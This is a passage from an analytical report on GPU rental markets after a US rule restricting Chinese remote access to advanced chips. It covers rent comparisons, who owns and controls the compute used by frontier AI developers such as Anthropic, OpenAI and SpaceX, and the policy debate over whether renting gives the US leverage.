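For example, if the rent for an H200 fell by 9% in Malaysia and by 4% in the United States, the estimated effect would be a fall of 5 percentage points. Subtracting the American change removes the effect of anything that moved both markets, such as a burst of demand for AI services.

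Some of the data exist. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of "SMM Southeast Asia Compute Rental Retail Price"* (2026) announced daily prices for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia from 1 September, which gives almost eleven weeks of prices before the rule. There are separate prices for on-demand rental, one-year contracts and three-year contracts. But these are the prices platforms advertise, and the announcement gives the H100 and H200 as examples, not the B300.

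The subtraction is also inaccurate if the rule lowers American rents. Asian providers that lose Chinese tenants try to rent their GPUs to Americans, which pushes down the price in the comparison group. If tenants didn't care where their GPUs were, rents in both places would fall by the same amount and the estimate would be zero, however large the real effect. The estimate is therefore likely to be too small. A study would have to check whether American rents fell more for customers who could easily use machines in Asia.

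Comparing rents for different chips avoids part of this problem. If Chinese tenants abroad mostly rented B300s, the gap between B300 and H100 rents should have narrowed more in Southeast Asia than in the United States. A researcher would still have to allow for tenants switching between the two chips and for new supply of either chip, which would also change the gap.

The most direct way to measure how much extra a Chinese tenant pays for being Chinese would be to compare one provider's quotes to a Chinese and a non-Chinese company for the same GPUs on the same day. A data centre can still serve both under the rule if it keeps its Chinese business below the threshold, though many chip sellers now forbid any Chinese business.

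Prices inside China are harder to use. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* quotes Liu Xiaolei, an analyst at Shanghai Metals Market, as saying that deals in China were scattered and the real prices hard to see. The company's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) describes a daily index, published since 21 September, that converts several chips into H100 equivalents. It includes Huawei's Ascend 910B and Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, but not the B300.

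All these comparisons should be easier to make once BIS's licensing decisions take effect. If BIS refuses most licences, Chinese tenants will have to leave around 17 February 2027, and rents at the data centres that served them should fall further than elsewhere. If BIS grants most of them, or if rents fall equally everywhere, lost Chinese demand becomes a less convincing explanation.

### Banks, earlier controls and safety conditions

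Banks have checked customers for decades, but it is unclear how much of the cost they have recovered through fees and interest rates. Their experience might not apply to GPU rental, because a bank can open more accounts without waiting months for equipment. Its supply is therefore more elastic, and it can probably pass on more of a new cost in the short run than a GPU provider can.

Earlier chip controls offer a rough precedent for the effect of exclusion on prices. Prices for B300 servers in China nearly doubled between late 2025 and April 2026, and The Standard's sources said the sharpest rise followed the American prosecution in March of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. The legal ban hadn't changed, but stricter enforcement made it harder to get round, which apparently raised prices a great deal. The doubling doesn't reflect enforcement alone, because the sources also mentioned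 strong demand from Chinese technology companies, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* attributed higher H100 rents over roughly the same period to growing use of AI.

It is also unclear whether anyone has estimated how much a safety condition would add to the rent. Renting 10,000 B300s for a 90-day training run, for example, would cost about $155 million at $7.19 per GPU-hour. If safety tests and the paperwork to prove them cost $1 million, they would add 0.6%. If the developer also had to wait a week for approval with the GPUs idle, the wait would add $12 million, or nearly 8%. A government could therefore limit the cost more by deciding quickly than by shortening the forms, and a developer could reduce it by using the GPUs for other work during the wait.

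Who bears that cost depends on how many tenants the condition covers. If it applied to only a few developers, they would pay nearly all of it, because providers could rent the same GPUs to someone else at the going rate. If it applied to most large tenants, they would be willing to pay a little less for compute. With the number of GPUs fixed, rents would then fall, and providers would bear much of the cost even though the law placed the duty on their tenants.

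## Who controls the hardware that trains frontier models

A company that rents a GPU pays for some rights over it, while the provider, the provider's lenders and the chip seller keep others. Five rights matter most for control:

- Title is legal ownership. The owner can sell the chip or pledge it to a lender.
- Operation means running the machines and the building. Whoever does this can physically switch a customer off.
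- Allocation means choosing who gets capacity when there isn't enough for everyone.
- Use means deciding what runs on the chips.
- Termination is the right to end the arrangement. An owner who has it can take the capacity back, and a tenant who has it can stop paying.

Google holds all five over the chips it uses to train its Gemini models. Most other developers of the most capable ("frontier") models hold only some. The table compares four arrangements, using contract terms that Tom's Hardware took from Anthropic's share prospectus.

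| Hardware | Owner | Operator | Who decides what runs | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs, used for Gemini | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| Google's TPUs, rented to Anthropic | Google | Google | Anthropic | Anthropic, but only after a serious breach by Google |
| TPUs that Anthropic leases through Broadcom | A lessor | Data centre companies that Anthropic hires | Anthropic | Neither side, unless the other defaults |
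| Colossus GPUs rented to Anthropic | SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic | Either side, from early 2027 |

The hardware's owner may have nothing to do with AI. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investment platform Augment, describes a debt deal of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been arranging. A special-purpose company would use the money to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. The lenders would have almost no say in what Anthropic trained, but if Anthropic stopped paying rent, they could probably choose who used the TPUs next.

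### Who owns AI compute and who uses it

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All other owners, including neoclouds, held the remaining 29%. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google alone held about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of Google's compute came from its own TPUs.

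These are estimates because companies don't publish their chip inventories. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that revenue among the hyperscalers using analysts' figures, then adjusts for each company's reported investment. Any error in the analysts' figures affects the 71%.

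The 71% also includes chips that hyperscalers don't rent out. Epoch AI counts Meta as a hyperscaler, although Meta uses most of its chips itself. According to Epoch AI, Google divides its chips between Google DeepMind, other internal work and cloud customers. But hyperscalers also rent chips from other companies, as Microsoft does from CoreWeave.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025. It gives each total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power.

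| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% interval | Where the compute comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mainly SpaceX's own data centres |

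By the middle estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 48% of the five developers' total compute, and that compute belonged to others. The five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, but leading developers' share is rising.

The estimates include compute used to answer users' queries as well as compute used for research and training. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and manages all its compute as one shared pool, according to Tom's Hardware. A tenant that controls such a pool can generally move chips from answering queries to training without asking its provider.

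### How each developer obtains its compute

OpenAI has announced some of the largest deals. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) lists a five-year, $300 billion partnership with Oracle, as well as ten gigawatts of capacity with Nvidia and six with AMD, both chip designers. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so most of this capacity was planned for later years. As of late October 2026, its only filing for a share sale was confidential, so outsiders know much less about who can cancel OpenAI's contracts than about who can cancel Anthropic's.

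In its filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends as far as 2045. The table lists the main contracts. The Google and Microsoft figures come from the same filing, as reported in TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*, and most of the others come from Tom's Hardware.

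| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Five years per lease | Only if Broadcom defaults |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to correct |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Deliveries in 2028–2031 | Not stated |
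| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to correct |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | $47.2–49.2 billion | 2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | After a similar breach or missed targets |
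| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Either side can now end $34.9 billion of it |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Over $20 billion expected | Deliveries start in 2027 | Only after a serious breach that AMD fails to correct |

Tom's Hardware quotes the Broadcom figure as excluding interest. Interest therefore probably doesn't explain why UA.News put Anthropic's five-year leases at only $125.2 billion.

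A building's landlord can affect who controls the chips inside it. Lambda, a neocloud, missed a deadline for leasing a data centre, which gave both Lambda and Anthropic the right to cancel most of their contract. Neither has given notice, and Anthropic says it doesn't currently intend to. The larger danger for a neocloud's customers is that the neocloud runs out of money. Elon Musk has predicted that many of the more than 200 neoclouds will fail because lenders have almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026). He competes with those companies, but CoreWeave's debts suggest the risk is real. If a neocloud failed, its lenders could choose who ran the machines.

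Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory don't have to worry about a cloud supplier ending their contract, but they compete with other parts of their own companies for chips. Google's managers also decide how much compute to offer outsiders, including Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers might favour their own AI products when they allocate capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The minimum payments in Anthropic's Google contract don't remove that risk for capacity beyond what it has already reserved.

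SpaceX trains its Grok models on some of its own machines and rents others to Anthropic and Google. Google also rents hardware to Anthropic.

### Anthropic's lease from SpaceX

SpaceX disclosed its computing lease with Anthropic in its prospectus in May 2026. According to the passage that Willison reproduces, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, but either company can end the lease on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion if the lease runs its full length.

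Musk then said that SpaceX had agreed to lease the capacity for only 180 days. According to The Tech Portal, either side could give 90 days' notice after that. The two accounts are compatible because the payment terms last until 2029 only if neither company leaves, and each is committed for only about nine months. Anthropic's firm commitment under the May terms was therefore at most about $11 billion, a quarter of the headline figure.

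The companies expanded the arrangement several times before October. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, gives the new total as "up to" $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times. SpaceX was due to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026.

| | May terms | October terms |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if nobody cancels | Nearly $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
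| When either side can first give notice | After 180 days | January 2027 for one contract, March 2027 for the other |
| Most that Anthropic must pay | About $11 billion | About $22 billion from December 2026 |

Anthropic would pay about $22 billion if it paid the full $3.1 billion a month for seven months, from December to the end of June, when a notice given at the end of March would take effect. The true figure is lower because Anthropic could leave one of the contracts earlier. Even $22 billion is less than a fifth of the headline figure.

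SpaceX also trains a competing model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, one of the two sites where Anthropic rents compute. It told investors in May that it had enough capacity for its own models and its tenants, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*. Musk later explained why the deal was short-term, as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* also reports. His explanation and the May statement could both be true if SpaceX had enough capacity in May but thought it might run short later.

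Musk also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". The published terms give it 90 days, which would be enough to finish many training runs but probably not to replace the hardware. In late November, new B300s took at least twice that long to arrive. Anthropic would need to find GPUs that another provider had already installed, or make do with fewer. The harm clause that Musk described in May might let SpaceX act sooner, if the contract includes it.

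### How much each company needs the other

One customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX calls it only "Customer B" in its filing, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the matter. That seems right, because Customer B pays SpaceX's AI division, according to the filing, and no other known tenant was paying SpaceX nearly as much. Anthropic had overtaken the US government as SpaceX's biggest customer, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (2026).

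Only one other customer supplied more than 10% of revenue. Its share was 16.6%, and Infobae suggests that it may be the US government's agencies taken together. If so, Google supplied less than 10%, which is hard to reconcile with Udinmwen's report that Anthropic and Google together supplied more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Google's $920 million monthly payments were also not due to begin until October, after the quarter had ended.

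The 34.5% can be turned into a rough amount of money. SpaceX's revenue was $18.7 billion in 2025, or about $4.7 billion in an average quarter. Business Today reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 161.4% higher than a year earlier. If the year-earlier quarter was average:

$4.7 billion × 2.614 × 0.345 = about $4.2 billion from Anthropic

This works out to $1.4 billion a month, slightly above the May price, which would be consistent with SpaceX already delivering some of the extra capacity. At the full December rate, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the $7.56 billion in revenue that SpaceX's whole AI division had in the third quarter.

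If Anthropic left, SpaceX would keep the GPUs. In late November it was offering capacity for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, close to the average Anthropic paid under the June terms. SpaceX could therefore lose more from idle GPUs while it looked for tenants than from a lower price. Finding tenants for several hundred thousand GPUs at once would be difficult, though Musk could use some for Grok.

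Anthropic depends on SpaceX for a large part of its capacity. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five biggest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year after delivery, with SpaceX accounting for about $37 billion, more than any other supplier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter. Rent paid to SpaceX may make up most of the $5 billion of short-term compute in the title, if Anthropic counts a lease with a six-month minimum as short-term.

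Losing the compute it rents from SpaceX would not necessarily force Anthropic to cut off its customers. Most of Anthropic's compute goes to research, training and internal use, so it could move chips from that work to keep its paid services running. That would delay its next models, which would benefit a supplier with a competing model.

Each company could seriously harm the other in early 2027. Anthropic should need SpaceX less later in the year, as its TPUs from Broadcom and GPUs from AMD arrive. SpaceX would depend less on Anthropic if it signed more large tenants or needed the machines itself. I think Anthropic is more likely to benefit from the short notice period, since its replacements are already on order. But that depends on suppliers delivering on time, and Lambda has already missed a deadline.

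Anthropic's other large suppliers have more reason to want it to succeed. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the partners due to buy $26 billion of its shares privately alongside its public offering. Much of that money could return to them as payments for chips and rent. But the shares give them little formal control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), business partners mainly hold non-voting stock, and the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust elects the majority of the board. The suppliers' influence therefore comes mostly from their contracts and how they allocate future capacity.

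### What Chinese companies rented abroad before the rule

Before November 2026, Chinese developers could control what ran on many advanced chips they could not legally own. The largest reported lease was Tencent's deal with Oracle for 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia, and ByteDance and Alibaba were pursuing similar deals. If Tencent's chips were all B200s, they would equal about 227,000 H100s. That is more than a third of what Epoch AI estimates SpaceX used for its own AI at the end of 2025, and 300 times the limit in BIS's remote-access rule.

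Tencent would have chosen what to train, but Oracle could have cut off its access. For a Chinese company, renting was less secure than owning chips at home, where no American company could switch them off. But it provided newer hardware without the prices and risks of the smuggling market.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026, or roughly one unit rented abroad for every three inside China. Any such estimate is uncertain because Chinese companies rarely publish their leases and nobody has a full count of the chips in China. If smuggling made the compute inside China 20% larger than assumed, the rented share would fall from 24% to 21%.

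The rented chips may also have been more useful for training leading models than their share of total compute indicates. An overseas data centre can hold tens of thousands of recent GPUs in one cluster. The compute inside China includes many older, weaker chips spread across many sites, which can serve users well but are harder to combine for one large training run.

### Nvidia and the US government

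Nvidia no longer owns a chip after selling it, but it decides whose order to fill next. A neocloud whose business is renting out Nvidia GPUs has little choice but to accept Nvidia's terms, which is why Nvidia's rules on Chinese tenants spread so quickly.

Nvidia has less power over a customer that can use other companies' chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that Google's TPUs made up almost a fifth of all AI compute sold since 2022 (Google's share was 25%, and three-quarters of that was TPUs). Nvidia doesn't control who gets those TPUs. About half of the money in Anthropic's listed contracts is for TPUs, and about a third is for Nvidia's GPUs. If Nvidia refused to supply Anthropic's providers, Anthropic would suffer but could keep training models.

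Anthropic would find it much harder to replace Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories Anthropic's prospectus lists as a significant vulnerability. Nvidia also depends on factories in Taiwan, so it can allocate only the chips those factories produce.

Export licences also give the US government power over chips it doesn't own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can block a sale abroad or stop a data centre in Malaysia from serving a Chinese developer. It cannot use a licence to make a company sell chips or to choose what a lawful customer trains on them.

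This power also depends on where the hardware is. Colossus and Colossus II are in Tennessee and Mississippi, so BIS could not use the remote-access rule to end Anthropic's lease or to stop SpaceX from training Grok. BIS would have more control if the same companies built data centres abroad, for instance in the United Arab Emirates, where by July 2026 it had approved xAI but not Anthropic to receive advanced chips without a licence.

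## Whether rental conditions shift control

The remote-access rule leaves ownership of chips unchanged. If a Chinese tenant has to leave a data centre in Japan, the provider keeps the GPUs. Any shift in control depends on how the tenant replaces the compute, who rents the GPUs next, and which providers banks still trust. By early December 2026, tenants, providers and banks had had less than three weeks to react, and the licence deadline for existing rentals was more than two months away.

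### What excluded tenants can use instead

The Institute for Progress expected compute rented overseas to grow from 24% of China's total at the end of 2026 to 31% at the end of 2027, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). To replace all of it if they lost access then, Chinese companies would need 45% more compute at home than the institute had expected them to have (31 ÷ 69).

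Domestic chips are the obvious replacement, but there aren't enough of them. Chinese companies will supply up to 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, while demand will be well over 5 million, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei should supply about 1.6 million, Alibaba and Baidu about a million between them, and the chip designer Cambricon 300,000. These totals include both weak and strong chips. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, puts Huawei's planned output of its latest chip at about 750,000, less than half of its total.

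The rule also reduces this supply. About a million of the 3.5 million chips come from factories outside China, and the rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use those factories. TSMC has suspended some of these designers' advanced orders and is steering the designers towards older processes. If all the chips made outside China disappeared, Chinese supply would fall by 29% just as more customers wanted it.

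Even so, the largest Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, have started redirecting part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to four unnamed people who spoke to Reuters (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and was considering moving as much as half of its budget for buying and renting them. Huawei will probably remain Tencent's largest Chinese supplier, while Alibaba and ByteDance plan to spend more on chips they design themselves. None of the three had settled the amounts, because they didn't know how strictly the United States would enforce the rule.

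The companies may also buy less compute overall. Reuters' sources expected AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow and Tencent's total spending to fall in 2027. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. If they do buy less, domestic chips would replace only part of what the companies lost.

It is still uncertain how well Chinese chips can train a leading model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Success would be good evidence that Chinese developers can manage without Nvidia, but little evidence of the rule's effect, because DeepSeek was already training V5 by 20 November. Huawei has also put many of its newest chips into one huge site in Inner Mongolia, but Epoch AI estimates the site has about 7% of the computing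 power of SpaceX's Colossus II.

Chinese companies can also buy weaker Nvidia cards that US rules permit. They bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in 2026 and have ordered over 6 million of the new RTX Pro 5500. More than half of those orders came from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, at about $11,400 a card. Nvidia may make fewer than 3 million in 2027, and Tom's Hardware reports that buyers might get only 5% to 10% of what they originally asked for. A B300 has 3.4 times the memory of the new card and 5.7 times the memory bandwidth. The new card also lacks Nvidia's fast link between chips, which matters a great deal when thousands of chips train one model. It is better suited to some of the work of answering users' queries. The H200 would be a closer substitute, but Mint reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed chips of that generation to China.

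Smugglers have supplied enough Nvidia hardware for several large clusters in China, though industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that these clusters fall far short of demand.

Building data centres abroad gives Chinese companies only a limited way to avoid the rental conditions. Alibaba Cloud opened its sixth site in Malaysia on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, but since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary. Using Huawei chips there would also be risky, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using them without authorisation could break US export rules even outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips*.

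Some Chinese developers are instead looking into renting in the United States and Europe through local companies with no obvious ties to China. They may not need such intermediaries in the United States, because Chinese companies can still lease data centres there, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. If many did, the rule would have moved Chinese training to the United States, within easier reach of US officials. It is unclear whether any company has tried this since November.

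The shortage is already slowing some Chinese developers. Reuters reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and that Moonshot had warned its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months. But compute was scarce before the rule. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July, shortly after releasing a popular model, and engineers at three Chinese companies said shortages had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year.

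A Chinese developer that moves to Huawei chips at home gets hardware that no foreign provider can switch off, but it will probably have less of it for at least a year or two.

### Where the freed capacity goes

SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese companies rented about 300 megawatts from neoclouds in four Asian countries, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Rally After Sell-Off*. At two kilowatts per GPU, that is roughly 150,000 GPUs. The estimate excludes rentals from larger companies, such as Tencent's reported deal with Oracle. If OpenAI took over all 300 megawatts, it would add about 16% to the 1.9 gigawatts it was using at the end of 2025, a useful gain but a small one compared with the capacity it has already ordered.

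Ronit Jain of Liquid Compute told Bloomberg that Asian neoclouds are trying to "broker" their spare capacity into the United States, according to The Business Times. He named no buyers, and Mint found none confirmed in the coverage.

In September, OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement with Firmus, an Australian developer of AI data centres, for dedicated capacity at two sites in Malaysia (Wang, 2026, *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity*). That was two months before the rule, so OpenAI wasn't taking over capacity that the rule had freed. The deal shows only that a leading American developer will rent in Southeast Asia if the terms suit it. It is not known whether any leading developer has taken up the freed capacity.

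Some owners are trying to sell their chips. CNBC reported that sellers had offered thousands of B300s since the rule came out, as relayed in *Thousands of Nvidia B300s reportedly go up for sale* (Stan, 2026). Jack Duhamel, president of the hardware marketplace GPU Mart, said one seller had given the rule as its reason. Two other people said the chips were meant for data centres that would have served Chinese companies. These sales are small compared with what a leading developer uses. Even 5,000 B300s match only about 17,000 H100s in computing power, or 1% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

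A provider that sells a GPU instead of renting it to a new tenant can no longer switch it off. Little changes if another provider buys it, but resellers in Shenzhen ask several times the American price for B300s, which gives middlemen a strong reason to smuggle them into China. A Chinese company could then own hardware that it would otherwise have rented. Nobody has shown that any of the B300s now on offer went to China, but the rule makes smuggling more likely if it leaves providers short of money and holding chips they can't rent out.

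### American hyperscalers and local neoclouds

The licence exclusion for American companies gives Microsoft a clear advantage over a Malaysian neocloud that wants the same chips. Hyperscalers can also spread the cost of customer checks over far more GPUs, though that probably saves only a few cents an hour. Their largest advantage may be that they can usually do without their Chinese tenants, while a neocloud that loses them may be unable to repay its loans.

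Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand for Malaysian data centres to stay strong but to shift towards American customers and operators without Chinese links, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*. Projects totalling 12.3 gigawatts already have an electricity supply in Malaysia, and the analysts think hyperscalers that face obstacles at home could use some of that capacity. Analysts who spoke to The Straits Times were gloomier and thought both Chinese and American companies might invest less in the region, in which case the hyperscalers would gain a larger share of a smaller market.

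Banks have already reacted by reassessing plans to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that was going to provide compute to ByteDance, one person told the Wall Street Journal. Aolani said it was working to remain compliant.

DayOne, which owns data centres in several Southeast Asian countries, told its lenders in late November that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts, enough for about 9,000 GPUs. DayOne has paused its planned US share sale, and people familiar with the matter said it would have to cut every link with Megaspeed to win investors back, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. The immediate cause of DayOne ending the contracts was BIS's listing of Megaspeed, rather than the remote-access rule. Another landlord,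 Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed in February, and American banks that had lent to its Malaysian site then tightened their loan terms.

*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* in The Straits Times reported that, after the listing, the Malaysian government also had operators told not to host or serve Megaspeed or the six companies listed with it. A neocloud can therefore lose its building or its loan before BIS decides on its licence. That gives landlords and lenders more say over who may rent compute, although neither can see what a tenant is running.

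The worst financial news came from Datasection, a Japanese neocloud, which cut its revenue forecast for the year to March 2027 by 89%, from 162 billion yen to 17 billion, and whose shares lost half their value in four days, according to UDN's *美擴大AI管制 日本新雲端龍頭踩雷 台鏈恐受波及*. Tencent was reportedly its main customer, and UDN attributes the cut to cancelled Chinese orders. Datasection itself blamed delays at three new data centres due to start opening in July, and slow progress on other projects. Those problems began well before November, so the rule probably added to existing difficulties.

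Share prices elsewhere are even harder to interpret. CoreWeave's shares fell by 26% in the week the rule took effect, Nebius's by 30% and those of Iren, another neocloud, by 36%. CoreWeave plans 360 megawatts in Indonesia, but it is based in the United States and should qualify for the exclusion. If investors had been reacting mainly to the exclusion, CoreWeave's shares should have held up better.

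Investors had other worries. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a server maker, said its financing arm had not lent to neoclouds. Nebius had cut its revenue forecast while planning to spend at least $40 billion on equipment and buildings in 2027. International Business Times' *Nebius Stock Plunges 11% Toward 52-Week Low* also mentions fears of higher interest rates. It is unclear whether, by early December, the rule had caused any neocloud to close, merge or leave Southeast Asia.

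### Buying a cluster to escape conditions

A developer that owns its cluster doesn't have to meet a provider's customer checks or safety conditions. There is no clear case of a leading developer buying hardware to avoid them, and cost and speed are enough to explain known arrangements such as SpaceX's Colossus sites and Anthropic's five-year TPU leases.

American developers have faced few rental conditions that they might want to avoid. The remote-access rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, and California's duties on cluster operators never became law. The closest thing to a safety condition on a leading developer is Elon Musk's remark about taking compute back from Anthropic. Anthropic's leases through Broadcom would protect it from a provider that changed its mind, but any company that relied so heavily on rented machines would value that protection, regardless of Musk's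 remark. So the lack of examples of developers avoiding such conditions is weak evidence of what they would do if a government imposed a strict condition on all of them.

In China the rule is encouraging companies to own hardware rather than rent it. Tencent is shifting its budget because it expects that providers may no longer be allowed to serve it, however it answers their questions, and not because it wants to avoid the questions.

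### The argument over renting as leverage

Supporters of the rule think controls on chip sales do little if companies that can't buy the chips can rent them. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in the House. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported his argument that cloud access gives China "a real tool to sidestep" US export restrictions. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reported that John Moolenaar of the House committee on China called the November rule an important step.

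Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and three other signatories made the most detailed case in a letter to Senate leaders. They pointed out that Tencent had reportedly gained access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection without owning any. If those were all B200s, they would total 45 times the threshold BIS later set. The signatories also cited iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions that had reportedly used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

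The letter also cited a Georgetown University study of thousands of the Chinese military's AI contracts, which found that nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership. If that is right, a provider can't keep its compute from the military just by refusing firms with obvious military ties. It would have to find out whom each Chinese customer sells to, or refuse all Chinese customers.

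Egan and Heim made the best-known case for continuing to rent out compute. They argued that a provider can cut off a dangerous customer, but nobody can recall an exported chip. They also expected a blanket ban to push China towards its own hardware.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia makes a related argument that is easily confused with this one. He has warned that Huawei will fill any market American companies have to leave, and that whoever sets the technical standard will shape the industry. Nvidia would profit if governments agreed with him. His argument also supports selling chips to China, and no provider could switch those chips off once they were sold. Someone could accept Egan and Heim's reasoning and still want to ban every such sale.

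Supporters of the ban can reply that a provider's ability to switch off the GPUs is useful only if the provider knows when to do so and wants to. A provider normally can't see what a tenant is training. Some of the providers were small companies in Singapore or Japan that depended on rent from Chinese customers. It is unclear whether any of them ever cut off a Chinese developer because of what it was building. Switching off the GPUs also won't take back a model that a tenant has already trained and copied.

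Renting may not keep China dependent on American technology. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told the Wall Street Journal that Beijing had already decided it could not rely on democratic countries' technology. Beijing's refusal to approve large imports of H200 chips, which the United States is willing to license, is consistent with his account.

On the other hand, BIS can set the November rule's February deadline for Chinese tenants only because providers can close their accounts. If those companies had bought the same chips and installed them in Shenzhen, BIS could not have cut off their access. A general exclusion, however, gives up most of this leverage at once. The US government could have threatened to cut off a particular company if it worked for the military, but that threat will mean little once the company has moved to Huawei.

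No one properly tested supervised renting, either. Egan and Heim proposed it together with identity checks, a reporting office and the power to stop a customer. Chinese companies rented compute for years with few or none of these in place, so their experience mainly shows the weakness of unsupervised renting.

The two sides' positions partly overlap. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorses the bill and calls for cloud providers both to run know-your-customer checks and to stop serving barred customers. The rule allows case-by-case licences, so BIS could approve some rentals on condition that the provider monitors them closely.

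Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told NPR that the rule would slow Chinese AI companies but leave Chinese chipmakers with the whole home market (Pak 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). The slowdown should come first, since Huawei can't quickly make enough chips to replace those that Chinese companies rented. The policy consultant Paul Triolo said Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia's chips but that domestic supply could start to improve in 2027. There is good reason to support the rule if the next two years will decide the competition in AI, but the help it gives Huawei becomes a greater concern if the competition lasts for decades.

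### What to look for in 2027

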